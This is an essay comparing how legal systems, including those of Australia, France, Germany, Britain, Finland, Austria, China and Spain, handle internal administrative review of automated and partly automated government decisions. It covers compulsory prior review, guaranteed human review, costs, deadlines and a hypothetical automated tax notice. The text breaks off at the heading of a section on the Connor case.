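# Internal administrative review of automated decisions: how legal systems compare

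## What internal review is, and what changes when a computer decides

In an internal review, the authority that made an administrative decision, or a higher authority in the same administration, reconsiders it at the request of the person concerned. An administrative decision is a public authority's ruling on one person's case under powers given by legislation, such as a tax assessment, the refusal of a disability benefit, the allocation of a school place or the release of a parcel at customs. Someone who thinks the ruling is wrong can often request a review before going to court, or instead of doing so.

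Authorities have used computers for decades to prepare such decisions. In some fields, computers now issue them without an official reading the case first. Internal review developed as a way for officials to re-examine a colleague's decision or their own. Its role is rather different after an automated decision, because the reviewer may be the first official to read the case.

### Internal review among the other remedies

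Internal review has different names in different countries (review, reconsideration, objection, administrative appeal), so it is safer to define it by function. Mullen (2021), in *Internal Review Systems and Administrative Justice*, counts as internal review any process in which officials of the organisation may substitute a different decision or require a fresh one. This power over the outcome separates internal review from a complaints procedure. A complaint may concern a rude letter or a lost form, and the authority can accept it without reopening the decision.

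Centrelink is the Australian agency that pays social security benefits. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Disagreeing with a Centrelink decision*, someone who disagrees with a decision can talk to the person who made it or ask for an internal review by an authorised review officer. If that fails, the claimant can appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which is outside the agency. Complaints about Centrelink's service are handled separately.

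Courts usually review decisions more narrowly than tribunals do. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how this works in Australia. In a merits review, whether inside the agency or at the tribunal, the reviewer considers whether the decision was right on the facts, the law and the policy, and can replace it. In a judicial review, the court considers only whether the authority reached its decision lawfully. If it did not, the court can order the authority to decide again but cannot make the new decision itself. Some courts elsewhere can. According to *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* (De Bellis, 2026), a comparison of eleven legal systems, German and French tax courts can set the correct amount of tax themselves.

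There is also the ombudsman, an independent official who investigates how authorities treat the public. An ombudsman can look for patterns across many files, which a person contesting a single decision can rarely do.

Internal reviews differ in depth. In a full reconsideration, the reviewer decides the facts, the law and any matters of discretion afresh, while a legality check covers only whether the first decision broke the law. *Recommendation Rec(2001)9* of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, allows both. It recommends that member states make internal review possible, in principle, for any administrative act, and that a court always be able to make the final decision.

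### Who looks again

Internal review may be carried out by the office that made the first decision, sometimes by the same official, or by a higher authority. French lawyers call a request to the original office a *recours gracieux* and a request to its superior a *recours hiérarchique*. SNESUP (2024), a French union of university teachers, tells its members that they can always seek administrative review in one of these forms, even when no rule requires them to. In China, a taxpayer who chooses administrative review applies to the higher tax authority, which examines whether the decision was reasonable as well as whether it was lawful (De Bellis).

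Centrelink has an internal reviewer called an authorised review officer, a senior officer who had no part in the first decision, according to the South Australian Law Handbook.

The legal scholar Peter Cane, whose work Mullen discusses, treats internal review as a matter of distance between the original decision-maker and the reviewer. Cane calls a second look by the same official reconsideration, not review. Mullen counts it as review, and this wider usage is more practical for comparing countries because Cane's would exclude much of what French officials do as *recours gracieux*. Distance still matters, because an official who rereads her own file knows the case well but has a reason to defend her decision. A more distant superior has less to defend but has to reconstruct the case from paper.

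### Two meanings of "compulsory"

Internal review can be compulsory in two senses, and they have little to do with each other.

Sometimes a person must ask the authority for a review before a tribunal or court will hear the case. This is called compulsory prior review. Centrelink claimants, for example, cannot seek external review until they have gone through internal review, according to the Law Handbook's *Appeal process* (2024). De Bellis reports the same requirement for taxpayers in France, Germany and the Netherlands.

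The other duty, guaranteed human review, falls on the authority. It may let a computer decide a person's case only if it offers that person a review by a human being. France adopted a rule of this kind in 2018, when parliament widened the use of administrative decisions that rest on automated processing alone. *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by the Defender of Rights, the French ombudsman institution, lists the conditions, one of which is that a person who appeals against such a decision can obtain human intervention.

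A body of law can contain either rule without the other. British social security legislation has compulsory prior review. Since October 2013 a claimant has had to ask the Department for Work and Pensions for a "mandatory reconsideration" before appealing to the tribunal, as Mullen recounts. The legislation also permits computers to decide. Under section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, headed *Use of computers*, a decision may come from an officer or from "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", and the permission does not depend on any offer of human review. A claimant who wants that guarantee has to look for it elsewhere, for instance in data-protection law. (In practice the point may matter less than it seems to. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by a British law reform charity, records the department's position that it automates processing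 steps and makes no automated decisions.)

In France, administrative review is optional except in tax and other fields where it must come before a court challenge. *Voies et délais de recours*, a notice of remedies from the Académie de Bordeaux, a regional education authority, gives the recipient of a decision a choice between administrative review and going straight to the administrative court. If a computer alone made the decision, the authority must provide a human reviewer for anyone who requests a review.

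French income tax falls under both rules. The Defender of Rights gives income tax calculation as its example of a fully automated decision, and a taxpayer who disputes the bill must file a claim with the tax authority before going to the tax court.

The consequences of a breach also differ. A person who skips compulsory prior review cannot take the case to court, while an authority that fails to provide guaranteed human review may lose its permission to automate. A rule that people must ask for review first does not settle whether a person or a computer will carry it out. Lyons and colleagues ask, as a design question, whether a review by algorithm would simply result in the same decision.

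### Automated and partly automated decisions

Few countries define an automated decision in legislation. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions*, surveyed the same eleven legal systems as De Bellis and found Spain to be the notable exception. Article 41 of a 2015 Spanish statute defines an automated administrative action as one that a public body performs entirely by electronic means, within an administrative procedure, without the direct involvement of any civil servant. Finnish Customs uses much the same concept, in which a computer issues the decision that closes the matter and no person checks or approves it.

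An automated decision is one that a computer issues in a person's case without an official first checking and approving it. In law it remains the authority's decision. In a partly automated decision, an official signs the decision but relies on a computer's calculation, score or proposal. The Defender of Rights gives the example of the French disability compensation benefit, where software helps calculate the amount and the local authority considers the result alongside other factors.

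The line between a fully automated decision and one that a computer only supports is clear on paper but much less clear in practice. An official who presses "confirm" on every result without checking any of them has not really intervened, and the Defender of Rights would treat those decisions as fully automated whatever the paperwork suggests. Wolswinkel (2022), in *Draft Comparative Study on Administrative Law and the Use of AI*, prepared for the Council of Europe, similarly notes that a system meant to support a decision may in effect determine it where staff lack expertise or time. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, makes this more likely.

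In France, university admissions boards rank the applications that arrive through a national portal, Parcoursup, often with the help of an algorithm. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, held that a university cannot rely exclusively on the algorithm to decide on an application. In 2018 Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne University received 14,777 applications for its law degree alone. Boards have about a month, so they would have to consider nearly 500 a day, including weekends. The Defender of Rights sees a considerable gap between the law and the practice, but does not blame the boards, whose task is partly impossible.

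It can also be hard to tell which step was the decision. In a case about a German company that calculated credit scores and passed them to a bank, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score already counts as a decision if the score plays a determining role in whether the bank grants credit. The Defender of Rights asks what this means for the risk scores that French family allowance funds assign to beneficiaries, which influence whom the funds inspect. If the court's reasoning also applies there, some decisions issued in an official's name are legally automated decisions.

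### Written rules and learned models

The kind of software also matters. A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote in advance, such as paying a set amount to a household with two children and an income below a certain figure. For a learned model, developers choose a goal and supply past data, and the program adjusts its behaviour to fit those data, so nobody writes out the rules. Wolswinkel describes a range from simple decision trees to deep learning, which fits networks with very many adjustable parameters to the data.

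Finnish Customs uses only rules that people have defined in advance, which makes its automated decisions much easier to review than those of a learned model. A reviewer can compare the program's rule with the statute, then check whether the right facts went in, though she may lack access to the rule or the skill to read it. With a learned model, there may be no rule to compare. The Defender of Rights notes that even the designers of such systems lose the ability to follow the logic behind a result. The French Constitutional Council has ruled that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's oversight and validation.

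### What the reviewer finds

Finnish Customs issued about 13.7 million decisions in 2024, and computers made around 13.4 million of them, or 98%. Customs automates almost exclusively decisions that give customers what they asked for, such as releasing a parcel, and hardly anyone wants those reviewed. If Customs intends to refuse a request, an official usually hears the customer and decides. However, a computer may reject a request to invalidate an import declaration, and it may close a case that has lapsed because the customer did nothing. How many people need a review depends much more on whether an authority lets the computer decide against them, as it can with a tax bill, than on the number of automated decisions.

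When an automated decision goes against someone, no official remembers the case, so the person affected cannot follow the advice to talk to whoever made the decision. An official who refused a benefit can explain how she interpreted a doctor's letter, but an automated refusal leaves only the data, the program and the output, if the authority kept them. Cane's idea of distance is also awkward to apply, because the nearest person may be a programmer who wrote the rule two years earlier and has never seen the file.

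Automation also changes the pattern of mistakes. A tired official may misread one form, but a program with a wrong rule gets every case with the same facts wrong in the same way, and a successful request for review corrects only one of them. This difference is one of degree, since a bad instruction can mislead a whole office of humans. Lyons and colleagues caution that individual challenges may never reveal a fault in the algorithm itself, such as a bias that leads to discrimination, and they suggest audits for that purpose. Automation may also lead an authority to set down its criteria, at least where people write the rules, and a reviewer can then test them. The Defender of Rights counts the setting down of criteria as a possible gain in fields such as nursery places, where officials may previously have decided opaquely.

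Finally, the review may be the first time anyone reads the file. In 2021 a French pupil applied for a place at an upper secondary school through Affelnet, the national allocation system, which rejected all her choices in the first round. Her parents knew her grades, could not understand the result, and asked to see the information behind it. Her score sheet showed 0.000 for school assessments. The education authority then corrected what the Defender of Rights calls a gross administrative error. Officially, the decision was only partly automated, because the regional director of education assigns places with the help of a committee. The Defender of Rights investigated, found no sign that the committee had been involved, and concluded that the computer had decided alone. The authority replied that a zero could stand for a pupil who was exempt or absent, but such cases are so rare that somebody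 should have checked.

The Defender of Rights received only this one complaint about the procedure but still suspects that it was not an isolated case. The parents caught the error because they knew something that was not in the system. Mullen points out that some reviews admit new information while others are restricted to the evidence behind the first decision. A reviewer restricted to the score sheet would have seen a zero but no grades to compare it with.

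## Why states adopted internal review: the promise of speed and low cost

Internal review is much older than automated decision-making. States adopted it mainly because they expected officials to correct mistakes faster and more cheaply than judges could. The Franks Committee, which examined British tribunals for the government, made the same claim for them in 1957, listing their advantages over courts as "cheapness, accessibility, freedom from technicality, expedition and expert knowledge". Half a century later, ministers made a similar case for requiring benefit claimants to seek a review by the department before they could go to a tribunal.

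### Simple errors and crowded courts

*Hallituksen esitys Eduskunnalle laeiksi hallintolain ja hallintolainkäyttölain muuttamisesta* (2009), a Finnish government bill to give review its own chapter in the general act on administrative procedure, traces the procedure to the growth of mass administration. Under unwritten rules, people had long been able to ask the authority that decided their case to reconsider. Around the middle of the twentieth century, authorities began to issue very large numbers of decisions of the same type, for instance on civil servants' pay. Lawmakers wanted a more flexible way than a court case to catch simple errors in these decisions, and in some fields they made review a compulsory first step.

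By 2009 the government was worried about the courts because appeals were increasing, some cases were taking longer, and a productivity programme was going to reduce the judiciary's staff. The European Court of Human Rights was also insisting on trial within a reasonable time. The government suspected that administrative courts were receiving disagreements that had never become real legal disputes. It wanted authorities to deal with these disagreements, and with the most obvious mistakes, without becoming courts themselves.

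German lawyers usually give three purposes for the *Widerspruchsverfahren*, the objection procedure that the Code of Administrative Court Procedure of 1960 required before most lawsuits against an authority. It lets the administration correct itself. It protects the person objecting more fully than a court can, since the reviewer considers whether the decision was sensible as well as lawful. It also reduces the courts' caseload.

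In France, some of the pressure came from judges. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government and is also the highest administrative court, published a study of alternatives to litigation in 1993. *Les recours administratifs préalables obligatoires* (2008), its study for the prime minister, examined extending compulsory prior review to more fields. The Conseil had a stake in this, since compulsory review would leave the administrative courts with fewer cases. *Les recours administratifs préalables obligatoires à la saisine du juge* (2008), which it issued for the press conference, described compulsory review as a flexible way of settling conflicts.

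French politicians still argue that internal review relieves crowded courts. An Assemblée nationale report on the 2026 budget includes stronger compulsory review among its measures to prevent congestion. It also contains a three-year plan to clear the backlog at the tribunal for parking charges. Motorists already have to request a review before going to that tribunal, so the requirement has not been enough to control its caseload.

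In their 2001 recommendation, the Council of Europe's ministers feared that growing caseloads would stop courts from hearing cases within a reasonable time. They expected alternatives such as internal review to be simpler, faster and cheaper, and to allow for fairness as well as strict law.

### The American case for going to the agency first

American lawyers call the duty to complete an agency's own procedure before suing "exhaustion". The US Supreme Court explained its purpose in two cases about prisoners.

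In McCarthy v. Madigan (1992), a federal prisoner sued for damages over his medical care without first using the prison service's grievance procedure. The US Supreme Court gave two reasons for requiring people to use an agency's own procedure before suing. The requirement protects the agency's authority by letting it apply its expertise and correct its mistakes before a judge intervenes. It also saves the courts' time, because the agency may settle the matter or at least produce a useful record. The Court weighed these reasons against the prisoner's interest in prompt access to a judge and ruled for him, because the grievance procedure had short deadlines and could not award money, the only remedy he sought.

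Woodford v. Ngo (2006) reached the opposite result, under a statute that Congress had since passed to reduce prisoners' lawsuits. A California prisoner had missed the prison's grievance deadline of fifteen working days, and the Court held that he had therefore not exhausted the procedure as the statute required. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, repeated that agencies can generally resolve claims faster and more economically than federal courts. He cited as a further benefit that an agency's proceedings sometimes convince the losing party not to sue. But when a prisoner doesn't sue, the reason may be that the procedure wore him out rather than that the answer convinced him.

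### The British reforms of 2013 and 2014

When Britain introduced mandatory reconsideration for benefits in 2013, the government's stated aims were to settle disputes as early as possible, reduce unnecessary demand on tribunals and encourage claimants to send in more evidence, according to Thomas and Tomlinson (2017) in *Mapping current issues in administrative justice*. The appeal came partly from the scale of the system, as the Department for Work and Pensions was making about 12 million benefit decisions a year and claimants were bringing around 150,000 of them to tribunals.

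The Home Office extended internal review to many more immigration decisions in 2014, for a different reason. Mullen recounts that ministers said migrants with no good case were abusing appeals to delay their removal, a claim that successive governments repeated but never substantiated. For most decisions, review replaced the tribunal appeal.

New Zealand's guidance for legislative drafters, *Creating a system of appeal, review, and complaint*, recommends internal review where many officials make large numbers of factual decisions, as with benefits, because review can correct mistakes without the cost and publicity of an appeal and can keep decisions consistent. It warns against substituting review for a right of appeal, which drafters still have to consider separately.

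### Who saves time and money

Internal review can save time or money for the person, the authority or the courts, but a saving for one may mean a loss for another. A person may get an answer sooner and avoid a stressful hearing. An authority may spend less staff time on a review than on defending an appeal. Courts and tribunals may receive fewer cases because some people stop after the review. But if a review takes two months and changes nothing, a claimant who goes on to appeal has lost two months.

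British departments have published figures that allow a direct comparison, mostly from the first years after the reforms. Employment and Support Allowance (ESA) is a benefit for people whose illness limits their work, and Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a disability benefit.

| | Internal review | Tribunal appeal | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, ESA | about 9 days (median, from February 2015) | 17 weeks (average for all benefits, April to June 2016) | Thomas and Tomlinson |
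| Time, immigration | 15.2 days (average) | 45 weeks (average) | Thomas and Tomlinson |
| Cost, benefits generally | £79.59 | £592 | Thomas and Tomlinson |
| Cost, new PIP claims | £55 | £211 for the department, plus £543 for the tribunal | Mullen |

On these figures, a review took days or weeks, while an appeal took months. A review cost about a seventh as much as an appeal on one estimate and about a fourteenth as much on the other.

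Reviews did not stay fast for everyone. The median wait for a PIP reconsideration reached 69 days in July 2019, although ESA claimants waited only about six days that autumn. The department had no deadline for finishing a reconsideration, which Mullen thinks removed one incentive to hurry. The Finnish Government, however, decided against a general deadline because officials might treat the maximum as the normal time, and instead proposed a duty to handle reviews urgently. It also had to consider that the European Court of Human Rights may count a slow review when deciding whether a whole case took too long.

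Many people who ask for a review would never have appealed. As Mullen points out, compulsory review saves money only when it prevents an appeal. If a review costs *r* and an appeal costs *a*, the state breaks even when the share of reviews that prevent an appeal reaches *r/a*. That share is a little over 13% at £79.59 per review and £592 per appeal, and about 7% with the PIP figures.

Neither threshold is high, and the reform may well have passed both. But Mullen found no evidence in the published cost data that it had saved money. The calculation also favours review by assuming that each avoided case saves the tribunal its full average cost, which is true only if the tribunal can cut staff or hearing rooms. When a tribunal overturns a decision that the reviewer upheld, the state pays for both procedures.

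The Home Office expected the immigration reform to save £261 million over ten years. When the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examined the new system, the Home Office had not analysed how much it had actually saved. It also had no reliable figures for the cost of judicial review claims, though it had predicted that there would be more claims once people lost their right of appeal. Applicants inside the country paid £80 for a review, while benefit claimants paid nothing for theirs.

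The Finnish Government was more cautious from the start. It expected lower costs and fewer appeals but said both were hard to estimate. It also intended authorities to carry out their duties under the new chapter without extra funding.

### What happened when German states abolished review

German states may remove the objection procedure from many fields, and several did so in the 2000s. Enough had done so that Wienhues (2009) asked, in *Gibt es das Widerspruchsverfahren noch?*, whether the procedure still existed. The states' reasons closely resembled those that other governments gave for introducing review. The Bayerische Staatsregierung, in its *Gesetzentwurf der Staatsregierung zur Änderung des Gesetzes zur Ausführung der Verwaltungsgerichtsordnung* (2003), cited scarce resources and an urgent need for faster final decisions. Seen this way, an objection that fails only delays the lawsuit.

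Bavaria first tried abolishing internal review in one region, Middle Franconia, from 2004. Two years later, in a bill, the Bayerische Staatsregierung (2006) reported that lawsuits had increased, but that the administrative court in Ansbach could manage with its existing staff for the time being. Authorities were spending more effort on written pleadings and court hearings and less on objections, and the government expected the two to balance out.

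People affected by a decision no longer had to go through an objection before suing, but losing in court cost them more than losing an objection would have. More decisions also became final because nobody challenged them. The government counted this as an offset to the municipalities' possible court costs, though people left with unlawful decisions would probably not see it as a saving. The government did not consider the data good enough to decide for all of Bavaria and asked to continue the trial for another year. In 2007 the state compromised by letting people in some fields choose between an objection and an immediate lawsuit, and abolishing most other objections.

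North Rhine-Westphalia abolished almost all objection procedures at state and municipal level in 2007. In 2014 it restored them for housing benefit, municipal charges, property taxes and several other fields. Restoring review added staff costs. According to an estimate in the bill before the state parliament, the state agency responsible would need seven more posts for food inspection, veterinary matters and animal welfare alone.

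In 2018 a member of North Rhine-Westphalia's state parliament asked whether abolishing the objection procedure had been a success. In its answer, *Hat sich die Abschaffung des Widerspruchsverfahrens bewährt?* (2018), the state government (Landesregierung Nordrhein-Westfalen) pointed to posts that the district governments had saved, but it could not put a figure on the overall savings and did not plan to estimate them. It had counts of earlier objections for only two fields, both related to housing, and only for 2004 and 2005. The court statistics did not separate the fields that had lost the procedure from the rest, so they could not show how many extra lawsuits the change had caused.

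A bill before the Landtag von Sachsen-Anhalt, the parliament of Saxony-Anhalt, proposed dropping objections in certain fields, which would free about 30 full-time posts for other work. The effect on the courts was uncertain, especially in building control and vehicle registration, where objections are common. An authority can count the reviewers it no longer needs fairly easily, but the burden on courts and the harm to people who do not sue are much harder to measure.

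Germany kept compulsory objections for social benefits, but its courts are also under pressure. Sell (2026), in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, cites figures from two welfare organisations and a lawyers' association. People filed about half a million objections against jobcentre decisions in 2025. In the first seven months of 2026, objections rose by 31% on the year before and lawsuits by about 19%. The smaller rise in lawsuits may mean that the objection procedure is keeping some cases out of court, but it is too early to say because lawsuits lag behind objections. Applications for urgent court orders, which someone who cannot pay this month's rent may need before the jobcentre finishes its review, rose by 125%.

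### Cheap because people give up

The main criticism of compulsory review is that it saves money by exhausting people. British advice organisations told a parliamentary committee that some claimants give up after an unsuccessful reconsideration, even though they still disagree with the decision. Mullen considers the evidence substantial but not conclusive. He also suspects that in 2013 the government mainly wanted to save money by reducing appeals, and that improving remedies for claimants was secondary. The break-even calculation would count an appeal as prevented whether the reviewer corrected the mistake or the claimant gave up.

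A fall in appeals is weak evidence that review works. Tribunal appeals fell when mandatory reconsideration began, but Thomas and Tomlinson caution that other factors may have contributed and that some claimants may have been satisfied with the department's answer. According to Mullen, appeal rates later rose again.

More decisions went unchallenged after the Bavarian trial removed the extra step of internal review. This complicates the criticism that the step discourages people from challenging decisions, since it suggests that the step was not the only deterrent. Going to court is discouraging in itself, and someone who would send an objection to an office may never file a lawsuit.

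Defenders of review also argue that correcting plain errors quickly most helps people who cannot litigate because they lack money, confidence or time. Sending a missing document to the department is easier than preparing an appeal. The Australian Administrative Review Council, whose reports Mullen summarises, expected internal review to help many people who would never have gone to an outside body. This is a good argument for offering review, provided that reviewers find the errors, but a weaker one for making people wait for a review before they can appeal.

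The legal scholar Terence Ison, a sceptic of internal review, accepted it on condition that it did not delay the appeal. Britain had such a system in the late 1960s, when officials automatically checked a decision about Supplementary Benefit, a means-tested payment, if the claimant appealed. In one sample from the time, officials settled 23.2% of the cases without a hearing. Mullen recommends this arrangement today. Claimants would make only one request, and the authority could still correct its mistakes before the hearing. The state would presumably save less, since fewer people would drop out between review and appeal.

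### The same promise for automation

Governments also automate to save time and money, and this affects the case for review in several ways.

Automation strengthens one argument for internal review, that it can explain a decision more fully. The Finnish Government observed that when authorities issue decisions in bulk, the reasons in the review decision may matter more than usual because the first decision is so brief. An automated decision may contain even less reasoning about the individual case. The errors can also be very simple, like the zeros on the French pupil's score sheet. An official with the right document can correct such a mistake in minutes, and it would be absurd to need a judge for it. The authority has already saved an official's time on the first decision and can use some of it for the few people who object.

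Consistency is a weaker argument for internal review when decisions are automated. According to New Zealand's guidance, internal review is valuable partly because it evens out differences between many decision-makers, but a rule-based system already treats identical data identically. Individual reviews are also an expensive way to deal with a wrong rule. At the British cost of £79.59 per review, reviewing the decisions of 10,000 people affected by the same error would cost almost £800,000.

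The American argument about expertise is harder to apply to automated decisions. The Supreme Court wanted agencies to have a chance to use their knowledge before a judge took over. When a decision is automated, no official has yet applied that knowledge to the case, which is a reason to let one do so now. But the authority had that chance at the start and chose not to take it, so it is less obvious why the person should have to wait while it gets another.

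Automation makes first decisions cheaper, but a human review costs as much as before and so makes up a larger share of what the authority spends on each disputed case. An authority that wants to save more then has a reason to automate the review as well, or to reduce the number of requests for one.

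## Where people must ask for internal review before going to court

Where internal review is compulsory, a court will usually reject a claim brought without it before considering the decision itself. De Bellis compared eleven legal systems on this point using a hypothetical case. In it, a tax authority runs a data-mining program that looks for signs of fraud in data held by public bodies. The program issues a notice requiring a Mrs Lupin to pay extra income tax for 2022 and a penalty. She had the same income and tax in 2021. The authority can explain the notice only by referring to the program.

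According to De Bellis, Mrs Lupin would have to ask the tax authority for a review before suing in France, Germany and the Netherlands. Britain also has a compulsory step, the "pre-action protocol". In China, she could choose between a review and going to court. Spain has several kinds of review. Austria is the only one of these countries where review by the tax authority is "wholly excluded".

In *Case 5*, Zußner and Wang (2026) answered for Austria and China, and other experts answered for the remaining nine systems. Most answers are short and deal mainly with whether a court would annul the notice. They give less detail on what must happen before a case reaches court, and several look doubtful when compared with the statutes.

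### Checking the tax comparison

Article L. 190 of the French tax procedures code requires a taxpayer to submit a claim to the tax authority. The authority has six months to rule and must give reasons if it rejects any part of the claim. In Germany, the tax code requires a taxpayer to file an objection, and the agency then reviews the whole decision. Dutch law requires people to file an objection before they appeal to the court, and the authority must reconsider its decision.

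In Austria, section 262 of the Federal Fiscal Code, as reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 262 BAO*, requires the tax authority that issued a notice to make any inquiries it still needs and then decide on a complaint against the notice. This is called a preliminary decision on the complaint (*Beschwerdevorentscheidung*). The finance ministry's guidance, BMF (2014), describes this step as usually mandatory. In VwGH (2022), the Supreme Administrative Court confirmed that the Federal Fiscal Court can normally decide a complaint only after the authority has issued its preliminary decision and someone has asked for the case to go further. In a ruling published in Findok, the ministry's legal database, the fiscal court held that a tax office should not have sent a complaint straight to the court.

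An Austrian taxpayer files a complaint that the court may eventually decide, but the tax office has the first chance to deal with it. This is in effect internal review, because an official has to reopen the case and can change the result. Since the taxpayer does not file a separate request for review, someone who describes only the court's part could easily make the mistake of leaving out the tax office.

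In China, taxpayers must take a dispute over the tax itself to the higher tax authority before going to court, but they can take a dispute over a penalty straight to court. *China*, a guide by the tax lawyers Ye, Lan and colleagues, and Baker McKenzie's *National Procedures* both describe this rule. Mrs Lupin's notice includes extra tax and a penalty, so she could sue over the penalty at once but would need a review of the tax first. Before the higher authority would accept her application for review, she would have to pay the tax and any late-payment surcharge, or provide security.

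A draft tax collection law would end this payment rule by letting people apply for review without first paying or giving security (Liu, 2026, *税收征收管理法修订草案向社会公开征求意见*). The draft went out for public comment on 6 November 2026, after its first reading (Xinhua, 2026, *China solicits public opinions on draft amendment to Tax Collection and Administration Law*). Ye and colleagues expect that taxpayers would still have to pay or give security before going on to court. A Shanghai law professor told Chen (2026, *税收征管法修订迈出关键一步，增强纳税人权益保护*) that the law might need three readings and could take effect around the end of 2027 or in 2028 at the earliest.

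De Bellis lists three Spanish procedures but does not say whether any of them is compulsory. One is compulsory for state taxes. Under the General Tax Law, a taxpayer may ask the office to reconsider, but she must bring an economic-administrative claim before she can go to the administrative courts. Special bodies inside the finance administration decide these claims. De Bellis also makes a mistake about who must give reasons, saying that the taxpayer's request must set out facts and legal grounds. The Spanish contribution to Zußner and Wang places that duty on the authority's answer. A taxpayer who received a notice without reasons would find it much harder to comply with the requirement De Bellis describes.

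The British entry wrongly describes an informal step before judicial review as a remedy. Under the pre-action protocol for judicial review, a person writes to the authority before suing, and the authority normally has 14 days to reply. A judge can make someone who skipped the letter pay more of the costs but can still hear the case. The British contributor says that people "must" ask for reconsideration but also calls the process informal. Mrs Lupin would be unlikely to need judicial review anyway, because a British taxpayer normally appeals within 30 days by writing to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). The taxpayer can then ask for a statutory review by an HMRC officer or take the appeal straight to the tax tribunal. Review is therefore optional for most British taxpayers, although it is compulsory for most benefit claimants.

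The American contributors describe an appeal inside the Internal Revenue Service to a human official, who would have to explain the decision or cancel it. They think a court would be unlikely to consider the case afresh. This seems too pessimistic for disputes over the amount of federal income tax, because the US Tax Court decides those afresh and a taxpayer can petition it without using the internal appeal.

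After these corrections, Mrs Lupin would need a review of the extra tax before going to court in at least six of the countries: Austria, China, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. De Bellis says compulsory review is common because of the link between human oversight and the duty to give reasons. The history does not really support this, since most of these review requirements are older than any tax algorithm and legislators introduced them mainly to save time and money. It seems more likely that the countries already had compulsory review and then found a further use for it. For example, the Dutch contributors mention that when a system issues decisions in bulk, objections can alert the authority to an error early.

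The penalty can cause trouble in Germany too, because an objection to the tax notice does not deal with the allegation of fraud. If the tax authority thinks that Mrs Lupin was careless, it imposes a fine, and her appeal against the fine goes to a criminal court. If it thinks that she acted deliberately, the case becomes a prosecution. If she contests only the tax, the fine can become final even though she followed the instructions exactly.

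### Social security, and the terms of each procedure

For British benefits, the duty to seek review comes from regulation 3ZA of a set of 1999 regulations, quoted in the High Court judgment *Connor v SSWP* (Swift, 2020). If someone appeals before asking for this review, called a mandatory reconsideration, the Department for Work and Pensions "may" treat the appeal as a request for one.

Sweden's Social Insurance Code also bars an appeal to the administrative court before the agency has reconsidered its decision (*omprövning*), but the agency must treat a premature appeal as a request for reconsideration. In Canada, section 112 of the Employment Insurance Act gives a claimant 30 days to ask the Employment Insurance Commission to reconsider. The claimant can go to the Social Security Tribunal only after the Commission has answered that request.

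| Country | Field | Review | Time limit for the request | Payment or recovery meanwhile | Next forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Income tax | Claim (*réclamation*) | Generally 31 December of the second year after the bill | Taxpayer can ask to defer payment; security above a threshold | Administrative court |
| Germany | Income tax | Objection (*Einspruch*) | One month | Tax stays due unless the authority or court suspends it | Fiscal court |
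| Netherlands | Income tax | Objection (*bezwaar*) | Six weeks | Tax stays due unless the authority grants deferral | District court |
| Austria | Income tax | Preliminary decision on a complaint | One month to complain | Taxpayer can ask to suspend collection | Federal Fiscal Court |
| Spain | State taxes | Economic-administrative claim | One month | Tax usually suspended only against security; penalty suspended automatically | Administrative courts |
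| China | Tax owed | Administrative reconsideration | 60 days | Taxpayer must first pay or give security | People's court |
| Britain | Most benefits | Mandatory reconsideration | One month, with late requests possible | Decision normally takes effect at once | First-tier Tribunal |
| Sweden | Social insurance | *Omprövning* | Two months | Decision normally takes effect at once | Administrative court |
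| Australia | Social security | Internal review | None for most decisions, but 13 weeks for full back pay | Agency may continue payment | Administrative Review Tribunal |
| Canada | Employment insurance | Reconsideration | 30 days | Refused benefit stays unpaid | Social Security Tribunal |

Only the Spanish procedure suspends anything automatically, and it suspends only the penalty. Elsewhere, the person has to make a second request, persuade an official, or live without the money until the review is over. Someone with savings can manage this for a few months, but someone whose disability benefit has just stopped may not.

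### Missing the deadline

A person who misses the deadline for review usually loses the right to go to court as well, since the first decision becomes final. Some systems still accept late requests. The Canadian Commission can accept one from someone who has a reasonable explanation for the delay and always meant to ask. An Australian who waits longer than 13 weeks can still get the decision changed, but normally receives the extra money only from the date of the request.

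British claimants can ask for more time, up to 13 months after the decision. The department used to hold that if it refused a late request, the claimant could not appeal either. The Upper Tribunal rejected this view in 2017, in CJ and SG v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions, because it would have let the department decide who could reach the tribunal. A claimant who asks within the 13 months can now appeal even if the department thinks the excuse for lateness is poor.

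Late discovery is a particular problem with automated decisions. A person can often see at once that an official has misread her letter, but she may learn of a fault in a program only when an auditor or a journalist uncovers it years later. By then the deadline has passed for nearly everyone affected. The German contribution to Zußner and Wang describes a similar problem with Mrs Lupin's other tax years. She would have had to contest each bill in time, and the agency can no longer revoke the old ones.

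Some authorities can change their earlier decisions. Austrian tax authorities can amend a notice within one year, according to Chambers' *Tax Controversy 2026* (2026). Swift explains that the British department can revise a benefit decision at any time if it resulted from "official error". A mistake in the department's program ought to qualify, but the regulations define official error as an error by an officer, and lawyers could dispute who made the error when a rule is wrongly programmed. It would most obviously be the officer whom the Social Security Act makes responsible for operating the computer.

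### When the authority does not answer

An authority's failure to answer could keep a person out of court, so some legal systems treat silence as a refusal. In France, a taxpayer who has waited six months for an answer to her claim can go to court as if the authority had rejected it. In Britain, if HMRC does not finish a tax review within 45 days, or a longer period the two sides agree on, the review counts as upholding HMRC's view.

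Other systems let people challenge the delay itself. An Austrian taxpayer can complain to the fiscal court if the authority fails to issue its preliminary decision, as BMF notes, and the court can then set a deadline. The German Fiscal Court Code allows a lawsuit, normally after six months, if the authority has not decided on an objection within a reasonable time and has given no adequate reason for the delay. In China the reviewing authority has 60 days to decide, or up to 90 in complex cases. Ye and colleagues say that authorities apply these limits fairly rigidly. But the clock stops during mediation, and the pause generally has no fixed limit.

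Treating silence as a refusal gets people to court sooner, but when a decision is automated, a taxpayer can complete the compulsory review without any official having read her file. A computer issues the bill, nobody answers her claim, and the law treats the claim as rejected.

### Waiting without money: the Connor case

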